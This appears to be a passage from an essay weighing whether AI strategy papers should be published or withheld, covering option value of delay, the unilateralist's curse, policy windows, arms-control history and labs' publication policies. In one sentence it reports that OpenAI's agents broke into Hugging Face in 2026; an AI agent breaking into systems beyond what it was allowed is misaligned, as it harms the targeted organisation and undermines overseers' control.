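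Economists have studied this asymmetry in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Developers can build later on land that they leave alone now, but they can't restore a wilderness after building on it. If people will learn more in the meantime, preserving the land has option value, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. A simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves this value out. Option value exists even for people who don't mind risk, but the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis says that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

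Suppose an author thinks a paper has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 12 units of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. Suppose a year's delay would shrink both the good and the harm to 70%. If the author learns during that year whether the paper is beneficial, they will publish only if it is, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 7 = 4.2. If they learn nothing, they face the same gamble with smaller stakes, and waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84.

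The author doesn't know whether the year will be informative. If q is the chance that it will be, the expected value of waiting is 4.2q + 0.84(1 − q). This exceeds the 1.2 from publishing now if q is above about 11%, so even a modest chance of learning justifies the delay.

Economists measure the gain from waiting in two ways. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that the quasi-option value, which comes from Arrow and Fisher's work, is the value of learning to someone who waits. In the example, it is 4.2 − 0.84 = 3.36. The option value in investment theory is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 4.2 − 1.2 = 3. An author deciding whether to publish needs the second figure.

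### What a delay costs and what it teaches

The usual reply is that publishing too late to inform a decision is irreversible too. The OECD makes the same point about public projects, where both the benefits and the costs may be impossible to recover. In the example, the case for waiting depends heavily on how much of the paper's value remains after the year's wait.

| Value left after a year's delay | Chance of learning at which waiting breaks even |
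|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 70% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 20% | 100% |

If less than a fifth of a paper's value would survive a year's wait, the author should publish now, even if waiting would certainly reveal whether the paper was harmful. A paper about a decision next month usually falls below that threshold, while a paper on how to divide up galaxies loses almost no value in a year.

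The chance of learning also has to be judged by what the author could learn while the paper stays unpublished. Much of what matters, such as how a particular minister would react, may become clear only after publication, if at all. If the author waits and nothing relevant happens, the delay just lowers the expected value from 1.2 to 0.84.

Some useful information arrives without publication. Rivals may open negotiations, which would change how they read the paper, or someone else may publish the same idea and reveal its effects. The author can also ask a few careful people to review the draft. Suppose the reviewers identify the true case 80% of the time, whichever it is, and the author follows their advice. Waiting a year for their verdict is then worth about 2.7, more than twice as much as publishing now. If they finish within a month and the delay reduces the value by only 3%, the review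 is worth about 3.7. Option value is therefore a much stronger reason for a short delay with a definite purpose than for an open-ended one.

### The most optimistic author decides

Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb, but thought that ending the secrecy around nuclear policy was worth the risk. Bostrom and colleagues use the case to show that one dissenter can release a secret, though they don't claim that the magazine was wrong.

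They call the resulting tendency the unilateralist's curse. In their model, N people each consider an action, such as publishing a text, and each wants to take it only if its true value V is positive. Nobody knows V. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and overestimates are as likely as underestimates. If p is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful text for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does so is

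1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single author then wrongly judges the text worth publishing 16% of the time. The chance that at least one author wants to publish is about 50% with four authors and 82% with ten. This happens even if none of them is selfish or biased, because the others can't undo one author's decision to publish.

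If one of the ten authors resolves never to publish, the chance of release falls only from 82% to 79%. The curse is therefore a better argument for a norm that all ten share than for one author holding back alone.

### When authors make the same mistakes

In practice, authors' errors are rarely independent, because people who work on AI strategy read the same papers and talk to one another. If the correlation between any two authors' errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of the ten wants to publish the harmful text falls from 82% to 54%. It falls to 37% at a correlation of 0.8, and to 16%, the same as for a single author, if all ten always make the same error.

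Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make it less useful to ask the others, which is the most obvious remedy. If the errors are independent, the chance that a majority of the ten will approve a text worth −1 is only about 0.2%. If all ten always make the same error, a majority vote is no better than one person's opinion. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* illustrates this with a population in which 90% take their view of some topic from one guru. Someone who acts on the guru's opinion seems to be following the majority but is following one person. The private documents that Wei Dai read in 2019 apparently all made the same assumption about the cost of safety, so their authors might have learned little from a vote.

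Errors can also be biased in one direction. Authors gain reputation by publishing, which may lead them to overrate their own papers. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the argument, that such optimism makes a mistake more likely even when only one person can act. But if authors are generally too pessimistic, the curse may partly correct their excessive caution. Bostrom and his colleagues thought this might be rare, but it could happen in a community that worries a great deal about information hazards.

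### Vetoes and votes

A group that has learned about the curse may let any member block publication, but this can keep a valuable text from being published. If the text is worth +1 and each of the ten authors can block it, the chance that at least one misjudges it and does so is again 82%. Bostrom and colleagues count this as another form of the curse and mention the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a resolution.

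The table compares three rules for ten authors with independent errors.

| Rule | Chance that a text worth −1 is published | Chance that a text worth +1 is withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Any one author may publish | 82% | almost 0 |
| A majority must approve | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Any one author may veto | almost 0 | 82% |

Majority voting does far better than either extreme, but the authors must know about one another and share the text. If the text is hazardous, sharing it for a vote already spreads the hazard. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that an author who can't hold a vote should imagine one and follow the expected result.

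An author can also correct for the curse on their own, by asking what the text is probably worth if everyone else who has considered publishing it has decided against it. Experienced bidders at auctions similarly offer less than they think an item is worth, because the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most. In a version of the model in which true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do, each of two authors should publish only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. With a threshold of 1, four authors would release a text worth −1 about 9% of the time instead of 50%, and would still release a text worth +1 about 94% of the time.

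Strategy authors seldom know how many others have had their idea. If nine colleagues considered the nine-month memo and decided against releasing it, their silence is a reason for caution, but it tells the author nothing if the idea never occurred to them.

### Do mavericks do more good than harm?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour conformity. In their 2013 version, they concede that their principle of conformity could be taken to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. They add that earlier societies strongly discouraged dissent, so the unilateralist's curse may have helped by counteracting that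 pressure. It could do more harm in modern science, where originality is rewarded.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up the historical objection and argues that lawsuits, lost funding and loyalty to friends still put strong pressure on people to conform. According to the post, people already understand the dangers where caution matters most, as with weapons technology, so anyone who wants to stop a publication should name a specific harm. That is reasonable, but someone who believes a paper is hazardous may be unable to name the harm in public without causing it.

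Ellsberg's case also raises the question of who should have a vote. Only insiders could leak the Pentagon Papers, and the people most likely to favour a leak, such as opponents of the war, had no say. The 2013 paper warns that conformity can strengthen already powerful groups by helping them act together. An employee of an AI company who wants to publish what its internal results imply for government policy faces a similar problem, because a vote among colleagues who own shares in the company would be a poor guide to the public interest. Including outsiders in the vote would help, but they can't judge evidence they haven't seen.

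Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions already manage the unilateralist's curse in many areas. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for small risks of extreme harm, for poorly regulated areas and for new technologies, and that future AI combined all three.

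A strategy paper falls between these cases. No trial follows publication, but several people usually have to act before the paper does any harm, so advisers or critics may stop a bad proposal first. This protection is much weaker for an estimate that one company head could act on the same day than for a plan that a legislature would have to pass.

### Is good public strategy always hazardous?

In the 2019 discussion of the essay by Rozendal and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a more general argument for keeping strategy private (*All of Jan Kulveit's Comments + Replies*). Dai had leaned towards starting a separate public discussion, and Kulveit advised against it. He thought public strategy work probably had negative expected value because "if it is good, it will run into infohazards", and if it is bad, it will create confusion. He expected prudent funders to avoid funding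 it.

Siebe Rozendal replied that saying good strategy research always has information hazards was a very strong claim. His counterexamples were *The Unilateralist's Curse* itself and Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single agent. He considered both good, public and beneficial on balance. Kristoffersson, who co-wrote the essay with him, accepted that there were hazards but argued that if people could discuss *Superintelligence* publicly, they could also discuss the harmless parts of strategy.

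If Rozendal is right about these examples, they refute the word "always". A hostile reader seems to have little to gain from a warning about careless publication. But the examples don't show how much of the good strategy work is harmless. The dilemma also leaves out the size of the effects. A good paper may contain some hazard and still do far more good than harm, and readers can correct a confusing paper if they care enough to reply.

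Kulveit did not think the examples counted as public research, and asked whether Rozendal could see any public discussion that had led to Drexler's report. He doubted that anyone could do good strategy research in public without running into hazards, but thought a private process could still produce good public results. This is easier to defend than his first comment. Authors can argue over a draft in private, remove what is dangerous, correct what is confused and publish the rest. That avoids much of the harm on both sides of his dilemma, and delays publication without ruling it out.

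Reviewers in a private process won't notice a mistaken assumption they all share, so adding one or two reviewers from outside the usual circle could help more than adding five from inside it.

The dispute was also hard to settle because people who are convinced that a hazard is serious have good reason not to describe it. They may be right, but others can't check their claim. Another commenter, for example, thought that strategy research could raise risks mainly by drawing attention to dangerous ideas, and so thought it unwise to discuss the details in public.

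### First impressions

Early publication may also fix how people see an issue, because the first widely read account of a proposal often supplies the terms others use to discuss it. If officials first hear of a pause in AI training as a concession to China, or as the cause of one political party, they may reject a better version later because of the label. A commenter on *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* makes a related point about policy in general, which is that early steps in AI strategy can limit later ones, so an ill-conceived start makes mistakes harder to correct. The commenter adds that delaying a recommendation can do as much harm as making a poor one, or more.

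The worry that early framing hardens opinion against a proposal is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Trump read Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI as helping China, and a Chinese state newspaper read it as helping the United States, but the two governments distrusted each other before he wrote it. To show that early framing hardened opinion, someone would have to find people who might have accepted the same proposal if they had seen it later or worded differently.

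Waiting also doesn't stop opinions from settling, because other people keep writing. American officials were describing AI as a contest with China by 2021, and an author who waited for a better moment to describe it differently would have let that description spread unopposed. The worry about settling opinion too early is stronger for a question nobody has yet raised in public, because the author's own paper would shape how people first discuss it.

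A cautious author can instead write for specialists. *Informational hazards and the cost effectiveness of open*, a post on the EA Forum, recommends discussing dangerous ideas on specialist forums, in technical language and under unsensational titles. This probably makes a political quarrel less likely, at least at first, although AI assistants make obscure papers easier to find.

### A call to stop publishing altogether

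In 2024 Tamsin Leake, who works on AI alignment, made the broadest case against publishing, asking people to stop publishing ideas, insights and research about AI. Leake argued that far more people and money go into building superintelligence than into making it safe, so an idea that helps both groups equally may speed up the dangerous work more than the protective work. Leake also thought that safety work has more steps that must be done in sequence, so speeding everyone up leaves less time to finish them. On this view, authors should ask whether a text helps safety more than it helps the people building superintelligence.

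Leake anticipated the objection that most ideas are already public, and replied that wider attention can still do harm. Labelling an idea as dangerous doesn't help, because readers will infer that it is powerful. Leake wanted trusted researchers to share such work privately, but conceded that no system for this existed and suggested that people keep their ideas to themselves until one did.

Some readers replied that the field's best people can't think well under such secrecy. Others doubted that a safety researcher's idea would help AI companies much. They argued that these companies have more ideas than they can test and ignore most suggestions that arrive without strong experimental results, so the valuable information is which ideas work.

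That last reply is persuasive for technical ideas but less so for strategy, because a minister needs no experiment to act on an argument.

Leake's own test would nevertheless allow more strategy papers than the call for silence suggests. A paper on how governments could verify a pause would help people who want to slow AI development much more than it would help those who want to speed it up, and it would be useless unless other people read it. Leake also exempted writing that improves people's judgment or persuades them to stop building more capable AI, which covers a good deal of strategic writing, including Leake's own appeal.

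Lifeboat Foundation's *Any thoughts about the problem of open discussion of the catastrophic risks?* recommends discussing strategy openly but keeping dangerous technical knowledge secret. It argues that the defenders' strategy needs to be better than the attackers' technology. This rule is easier to follow than Leake's test, but it would allow publication of the memo on the nine-month lead, which could be hazardous even if it contained no technical secrets.

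## What are the reasons to publish without waiting?

An author who holds a paper back to prevent harm also keeps it from people who could use it, correct it or object to it. These losses are easy to overlook, because nobody can tell which official would have acted on the paper if it had been published.

### Ideas have to be ready before anyone asks for them

When a problem suddenly becomes urgent, officials seldom have time to work out a strategy from scratch. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon described American policymaking as three largely independent streams: problems that compete for attention, proposals that circulate among experts, and political events such as elections and shifts in public mood. A proposal has a good chance of adoption only when the three come together in a brief policy window. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that a crisis,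 an accident or persistent advocates can open a window. Only some windows open predictably, according to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves on before anyone can consider the options properly, so a solution may have to exist before the problem attracts attention. Most policy windows close unused. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon on successful advocates, who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". They have usually done much of what he called softening up, which *Policy Windows* describes as preparatory work before the window opens. Academics, civil servants and legislative staff criticise and modify one another's proposals until some seem familiar and workable.

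The summer of 2026 looks like a window of this kind. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Trump and six technology companies signed their accord at the end of September. Internal controls, external auditors and board committees were familiar from company finance, so nobody had to invent them in those eleven weeks. A scheme for verifying limits on AI training would have been much harder to produce, and anyone who began writing one in July would probably have missed the signing.

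An author could, however, be ready without publishing, by finishing the scheme and sending it to the right official on the day the window opens. That might work if the official already trusts the author. Otherwise, the official would receive a long, unfamiliar document that no other expert had tested, just when there was least time to test it. Circulating the scheme privately among a few dozen specialists could do much to make it familiar and acceptable in advance, but the author would have to guess which specialists will be advising the government when the crisis comes.

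An open window also helps whatever ideas are available, including bad ones. In a crisis, a published plan for sabotaging a rival's data centres would be as available as a published plan for inspecting them. Kingdon's model therefore supports publishing a proposal early if its author would be glad to see a hurried government adopt it. The model gives a much weaker reason to publish the memo on the nine-month lead, which contains no proposal.

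### How arms-control ideas reached the Soviet Union

Nuclear arms control is the best-studied case of strategic ideas spreading between rivals. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces arms control to an American "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Its members included physicists who had worked on wartime weapons and economists who used game theory.

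Their central idea was that each side is safer if the other can still retaliate after being attacked, because then neither gains by striking first. By this reasoning, missile defences could be dangerous, since a country that felt protected might be more willing to strike, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Adler cites a 1961 chapter by the economist Thomas Schelling as probably the best short statement of the theory.

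When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin rejected the argument because defending one's own people seemed plainly right to him. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. In Adler's account, the American government first adopted the experts' ideas as the basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and became part of the treaty.

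If he is right, a strategic analysis that rivals could read made both sides safer, though an author worried about enemy hazards would expect the opposite. The theory was useful to the Americans only if the Soviets understood it too.

The ideas also spread through private channels. Albert Wohlstetter's influential studies of how easily an attack could destroy American bombers and missiles began as secret reports at RAND, and much of the community's influence in Washington came through government advisory committees. Soviet and American scientists talked privately at the Pugwash conferences, which Rotblat helped found after leaving the Manhattan Project. Public writing gave these people a common theory to discuss, but it is hard to say how much influence the books would have had without the meetings.

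The Soviet government may also have had its own reasons for agreeing to the treaty. Missile defences were expensive and did not work well, and Soviet leaders may have feared that the Americans would build better ones. Adler argues that explanations based only on the balance of power are inadequate. This is plausible, since the theory helped determine which weapons the treaty limited. But the treaty suited both governments, so it doesn't prove that the theory persuaded either of them.

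A forum post recommending *The emergence of cooperation* compares Adler's arms control experts to the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI. The comparison is generous to the newer group, because many of the arms control experts had run wartime laboratories or advised presidents. It also leaves out the eleven years that passed between Schelling's chapter and the treaty. A paper published in 2026 that took as long would have its effect in 2037, a year before Ord's median date for transformative AI. That is a strong reason to publish early, but if transformative AI arrives in the next few years, a paper that takes this long will be too late even if its author publishes it today.

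### Errors that a closed circle shares

Private reviewers can miss an error that they all share, as Wei Dai worried had happened with the documents he saw in 2019. Publication lets strangers look for errors too, as happened with *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project published its forecasting model along with the scenario, and in June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal examined the model in detail. Among other problems, titotal found that a graph the group had circulated did not match the model's predictions. The group accepted some of the criticisms and disputed others. It had consulted many people before publication, so the error had been missed in a fairly serious private review.

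More readers also mean more people who might misuse a paper. Suppose each reader independently has a 2% chance of noticing and reporting a serious flaw, and a 0.1% chance of using the paper to cause harm. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

| Readers | Chance that someone reports the flaw | Chance that someone misuses the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
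| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 26% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The first few hundred readers supply nearly all the correction, but the danger keeps growing as more people read the paper. An advocate of caution can fairly conclude that a hazardous paper should go to many reviewers but not to everyone. If a paper carries no real hazard, every entry in the last column is zero, and there is no reason to stop at 300 readers.

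The weak point is the assumption that readers are independent. Three hundred people the author already knows may share a blind spot, and would then be no more useful than a much smaller group of strangers. The author also may not know who would see the flaw, and so can't invite them. Publishing lets such people come forward on their own, as titotal did. But strategic claims are hard to test, so publishing also attracts confident critics who are wrong, and the author may struggle to tell them from the useful ones.

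### Kantrowitz's weapon of openness

Kantrowitz (1989), a physicist at Dartmouth College, thought that secrecy harms the people who keep the secrets. His essay *The Weapon of Openness* takes its title from Niels Bohr's remark that secrecy is a dictatorship's best weapon and openness should be a democracy's. Kantrowitz defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". He accepted that openness strengthens adversaries, but called it a weapon because he thought a society gains from it on balance.

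He gave two main reasons to expect a gain. A secret project can't easily call on outside experts to settle an internal dispute, so whoever has the most influence tends to win. Secrecy also hides waste and favouritism, which then become normal and spread to the organisation's later projects. On this view, secrecy works well for a short time because people who learned their habits in open institutions keep them for a while when they work in secret, particularly in a war, when everyone wants the project to succeed. The Manhattan Project could do well for that reason and still be a poor model for a permanent institution.

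The essay offers few examples and even fewer sources. One reader replied in an online discussion that many organisations have worked in secret for decades without obvious decline. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, probably discovered an important way to attack ciphers years before academics published it. Defence contractors did not seem much worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. Private companies also develop most of their products in secret, many of them very successfully.

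The reader agreed that secrecy does harm but disputed that the harm keeps growing. This matters for policy. Suppose secrecy brings an organisation 10 units of benefit a year and does 2 units of harm in the first year. If the harm stays at 2, the organisation should keep its secrets indefinitely. If the harm rises by 2 every year, it cancels the benefit by the fifth year, and by then the people who could notice may be the ones whose judgment has suffered. Neither side had measurements. Secret organisations can hide their failures more easily than others can, so their record is probably worse than it looks, but that is no evidence that it gets worse with time.

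The examples of successful secrecy also involve work that faces practical tests, which AI strategy lacks. A cipher either breaks or holds, and a company's product eventually has to sell. These tests expose some of a secret group's errors even when nobody outside can see its work. A group that debates in private whether a country should race or negotiate may go for years without any comparable test. Kantrowitz's worry that influence will decide disputes therefore seems more serious for secret strategy than for the secret technology he was writing about.

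### Taylor's charge against private strategy talk

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *The AI Timelines Scam* (Taylor, 2019) that predictions of very early AGI gained support partly because they brought their advocates money and influence. People had told her that they had to build AGI before someone less careful did, and that they had to discuss strategy in private so that others would not get the wrong ideas. Taylor wrote that such claims were generally "based on scary stories, not historically validated threat models". If people withhold the evidence for a danger because they think it is too dangerous to share, outsiders cannot check how strong it is.

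Some readers objected to the word "scam", because most of the people accused sincerely believed what they said. One agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about dates, but said that most of the
advocates of early dates this reader knew worked for nonprofits, and that many of the people Taylor criticised were AI professors. Taylor's doubts about early dates also look weaker now, since AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. But her complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on who was right about the dates. If the private arguments of 2019 were excellent, governments that never saw them lost several years in which they might have prepared.

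A reader who compared AGI with the atomic bomb gave a better answer. If someone expects AGI soon because two particular techniques would work well together, explaining the forecast would show everyone which techniques to combine. Giving only the harmless reasons would mislead people in another way, since they would judge the whole case by those reasons alone. Someone in this position can't justify keeping their reasons secret without revealing them, and a rule of distrusting everyone who keeps quiet would punish careful people along with careless ones.

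To get around this problem, others suggested that a forecaster could publish the probabilities and say roughly how much they depend on undisclosed technical reasons. Alternatively, a third person whom both sides trust could examine the secret evidence and report on whether it justified the secrecy. METR later did something similar at Anthropic, where it reviewed non-public evidence and reported its conclusions. This addresses the objection that nobody has checked the evidence, but outsiders still have to rely on the checker's judgment, and it works only if the checker can say that the secrecy is unjustified.

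One researcher listed three ways the lack of public discussion was harming the field. Safety researchers were more likely to plan for the wrong kind of AI, different groups kept working out the same arguments separately, and outside scientists had less reason to take any of them seriously. He also observed that secrecy offers less protection when the secret is probably wrong, as most predictions about AI are. This holds for technical forecasts, because a rival gains little from a method that fails. It is less reassuring for strategy, because a mistaken claim that a lead in AI would be decisive could still start a race.

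These arguments concern forecasts that rest partly on technical ideas. A commenter who sided with Taylor accepted secrecy for dangerous technical details but opposed it for strategy, arguing that bad strategic beliefs lead to foolish decisions. The opposing reply was that this is only a default, which specific knowledge of a danger can override. Both can be right, in which case an author who wants to stay silent needs to have a specific danger in mind.

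### Waiting for a date that nobody knows

An author who defers publication has to decide when to stop waiting. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that experts disagree so much about when transformative AI will arrive that everyone should spread their expectations over decades. He adds that the uncertainty probably won't lift until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be possible.

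A paper timed to have its effect in the median forecast year would be too late half the time. The full spread of dates shows the risk of waiting better than the median does. Ord breaks down Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It gives a 28% chance that such AI arrives during the present American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later.

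| Paper has its effect by | Chance that the AI has not yet arrived | Value the paper needs, compared with one that has its effect by January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 72% | – |
| January 2033 | 37% | 1.9 times |
| January 2037 | 24% | 3 times |

In the last column, a paper that comes too late counts as worthless. On Kokotajlo's forecast, an author who waits four extra years has to produce a paper almost twice as good to make up for the risk of being too late. Many papers would not improve that much, particularly if the text is already finished.

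Waiting reduces a paper's expected value less under Ord's own forecast, which gives transformative AI roughly a 10% chance of arriving within three years, 20% within five and 50% by 2038. A paper that has its effect in 2031 instead of 2029 would need to be only an eighth better to offset the added risk that transformative AI arrives first, and two years of new evidence might well improve it that much. But even under this forecast, waiting until 2038 is worthwhile only if the paper becomes 1.8 times as good.

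Instead of naming a publication date, an author could wait for an event, such as the opening of talks between the United States and China. This is sensible if the event is easy to recognise and leaves enough time afterwards. "Human-level AI" is hard to recognise. Ord compares such thresholds to a cloud on a mountainside, which is obvious from below but has no clear edge for climbers walking into it. In September 2026, prominent people already disagreed about whether AI had reached human level. Waiting for talks to open may leave too little time, because negotiators will bring proposals that have been circulating for years.

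Broad timelines also give authors a reason for restraint. If transformative AI takes decades, people who warned of an early date may lose credibility, and Ord expects some of this when 2027 passes. Some of his readers thought *AI 2027* should have used a later year for that reason, while another thought it more prudent to warn about a danger that could come early even if it probably wouldn't. An author can reduce the problem by publishing a strategy without tying it to a year.

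### When the people who know most can't publish

An author may also lose the freedom to publish. Insiders often have better evidence than outsiders, but they get it under contracts that restrict what they can say.

In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said that it would not take back anyone's earned shares and released former employees from the promise not to criticise it. If Kokotajlo had signed, he might have been unable to write freely about his former employer.

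Aschenbrenner says OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for showing three outside researchers a strategy document about the safety and security measures that AGI would require. He said he had removed anything sensitive, but the company considered a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 confidential. OpenAI disputed many of his claims, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Two months after his dismissal, he published *Situational Awareness*, a far longer document on the same subject.

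Other disputes were milder. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 partly because he wanted to publish more freely. He thought some industry limits on publishing were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's, but said that for him "the constraints have become too much". In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported complaints from current and former researchers that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish work that might help competitors or reflect badly on its own models. That December *WIRED* reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI believing that its economic research was turning into advocacy. OpenAI said it had broadened that research. In 2026 Anthropic withheld much of METR's most informative evidence for commercial reasons. Coxon warned the public about the companies only as he was leaving one.

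These cases show that an insider who expects to publish "later" may need to resign first. They don't measure how much important strategic writing the companies have suppressed, since the people with the strongest reasons to stay quiet don't appear in newspapers.

Whistleblower protections do little for employees who want to publish strategic analysis. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies argued in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mainly cover illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet subject to any law. They asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. A California law in force since January 2026 partly addresses their concerns. It protects certain employees of large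 AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or within the company, even if the company has broken no law. It does not protect an employee who publishes an essay on whether the country should slow AI development.

Government secrecy could be stricter still. When *The Progressive* tried to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the US government obtained a court order to stop it, under a law that treats nuclear weapons information as secret even when a private citizen works it out from public sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. No comparable law covers AI strategy, but if governments take over the leading AI projects, as Aschenbrenner predicted, many of the best-informed analysts would need official permission to publish.

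The prospect of losing the chance to publish can also lead people to release things they shouldn't. Someone about to join a company might rush out a half-finished argument because it seems like their last chance, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse. Without confidentiality, companies would also show their staff and inspectors much less. The argument for publishing before taking a job that requires silence is strongest when the author has already finished the analysis from public information and would publish it eventually anyway, since there is then little reason to hold it back. The argument is weaker when the author learned the crucial facts in confidence, because publishing them may end the access that other people's oversight depends on.

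### The claim of the people affected

People who have to live under a plan for managing the risks of transformative AI have a claim to see the case for it and to argue back. Most people never chose to run those risks, and the plan may decide who holds power afterwards, who loses work and how much danger is acceptable in exchange for faster progress. The other reasons for publishing concern results, such as better decisions or fewer errors, but this one would remain even if a private group could be trusted to find the best strategy.

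Sceptics can point out that most people understand little about how AI works. Researchers have found that people without technical training rely heavily on metaphors and on what prominent figures say, so the best slogan might win a public debate. Democracies also keep some military plans secret and remain legitimate, because elected representatives supervise the planners.

Voters' lack of technical knowledge is a good reason to let specialists design safety tests, but not to let them choose the goals. An expert on AI has no special authority on whether a 5% chance of catastrophe is worth accepting to stay ahead of China, and a voter who couldn't explain how a model learns can still have a reasonable view on that. The comparison with military secrets is a stronger argument for secrecy, but it assumes that someone answerable to the public has seen the plan. Nobody elected the people who shared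 strategy documents in 2019, and no legislature supervised them.

The claim is strong for a proposal that governments would impose on everyone, such as Plan A, whose critics objected to the power it would give officials. It is weaker for a figure that is mainly useful to a rival trying to win. The memo on the nine-month lead contains such a figure, but governments might respond to it by cutting short safety tests that also protect people in other countries. Citizens of the leading country could at least ask their representatives to read the memo in private. People elsewhere would face the same danger but have no representative to ask, so publication may be their only way to take part in the argument.

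## Which publication rules exist, and how would they apply to a strategy paper?

No general rule governs whether to publish a strategy paper. Several AI organisations have policies on what they release, but they wrote these mostly for technical research. Some governments require AI developers to publish facts about their safety work, but these laws don't apply to analysts. An author can still borrow from the rules and tests for technical papers, but a strategy paper consists of ideas, so there is no code to hold back.

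### Three organisations' policies

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research at the time but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing in the future". It expected sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" to become more important. A strategy paper is closer to policy research than to technical research, so the charter gives some support for publishing it. But the charter sets out no procedure, names no reviewer and gives no test for what is too dangerous to share.

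The prediction about technical research came true. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety. The prediction about policy research is harder to judge. OpenAI publishes policy proposals, but Miles Brundage left in 2024 partly because of limits on what he could publish there.

The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the same wording, but the company had begun to cite a newer document, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April. None of its five principles deals with publishing research. The closest it comes is a promise to be open about when, how and why the principles change. OpenAI (2026) said in June that the five principles shape how it builds AI and takes part in public policy. Altman also wrote that key decisions about AI should be made democratically and not just by AI laboratories.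 That would be difficult if the laboratories kept their strategic analysis to themselves, though Altman did not make this point.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted a stricter rule. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to make AI pursue the right goals, and nobody could predict whether such an insight would also help others build more capable AI. Its researchers also reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to judge an idea's danger before mentioning it to a colleague.

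MIRI expected substantial drawbacks, including more difficulty recruiting, raising money and getting useful criticism from outside. It also acknowledged that releasing a result later would give others less time to build on it and make them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

Only some of MIRI's reasons for withholding research apply to strategy. Like MIRI's researchers, strategists may think better in private. But MIRI also believed that withholding its early results deprived outsiders of little, because hardly anyone could use them yet. It compared them to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced the theory to a few equations. A minister can use a strategy draft as soon as it is readable, so withholding it deprives outsiders of more and releasing it is more dangerous.

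By 2024 MIRI had turned to public advocacy. MIRI (2024) said that it now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that policy and communication would probably come before research. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said that it had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time and relatively more hopeful about governments. At the end of that year it was setting up several new teams (MIRI, 2024). A staff member, replying to a forum post by Roko, said that MIRI was doing much less alignment research than before. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

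MIRI could argue publicly for a halt without breaking its 2018 rule, because the rule was about technical research. An organisation can consistently believe that its technical insights are too risky to share and that its case for a halt should reach as many readers as possible. If the rule still applies in 2026, it covers only a small part of MIRI's work.

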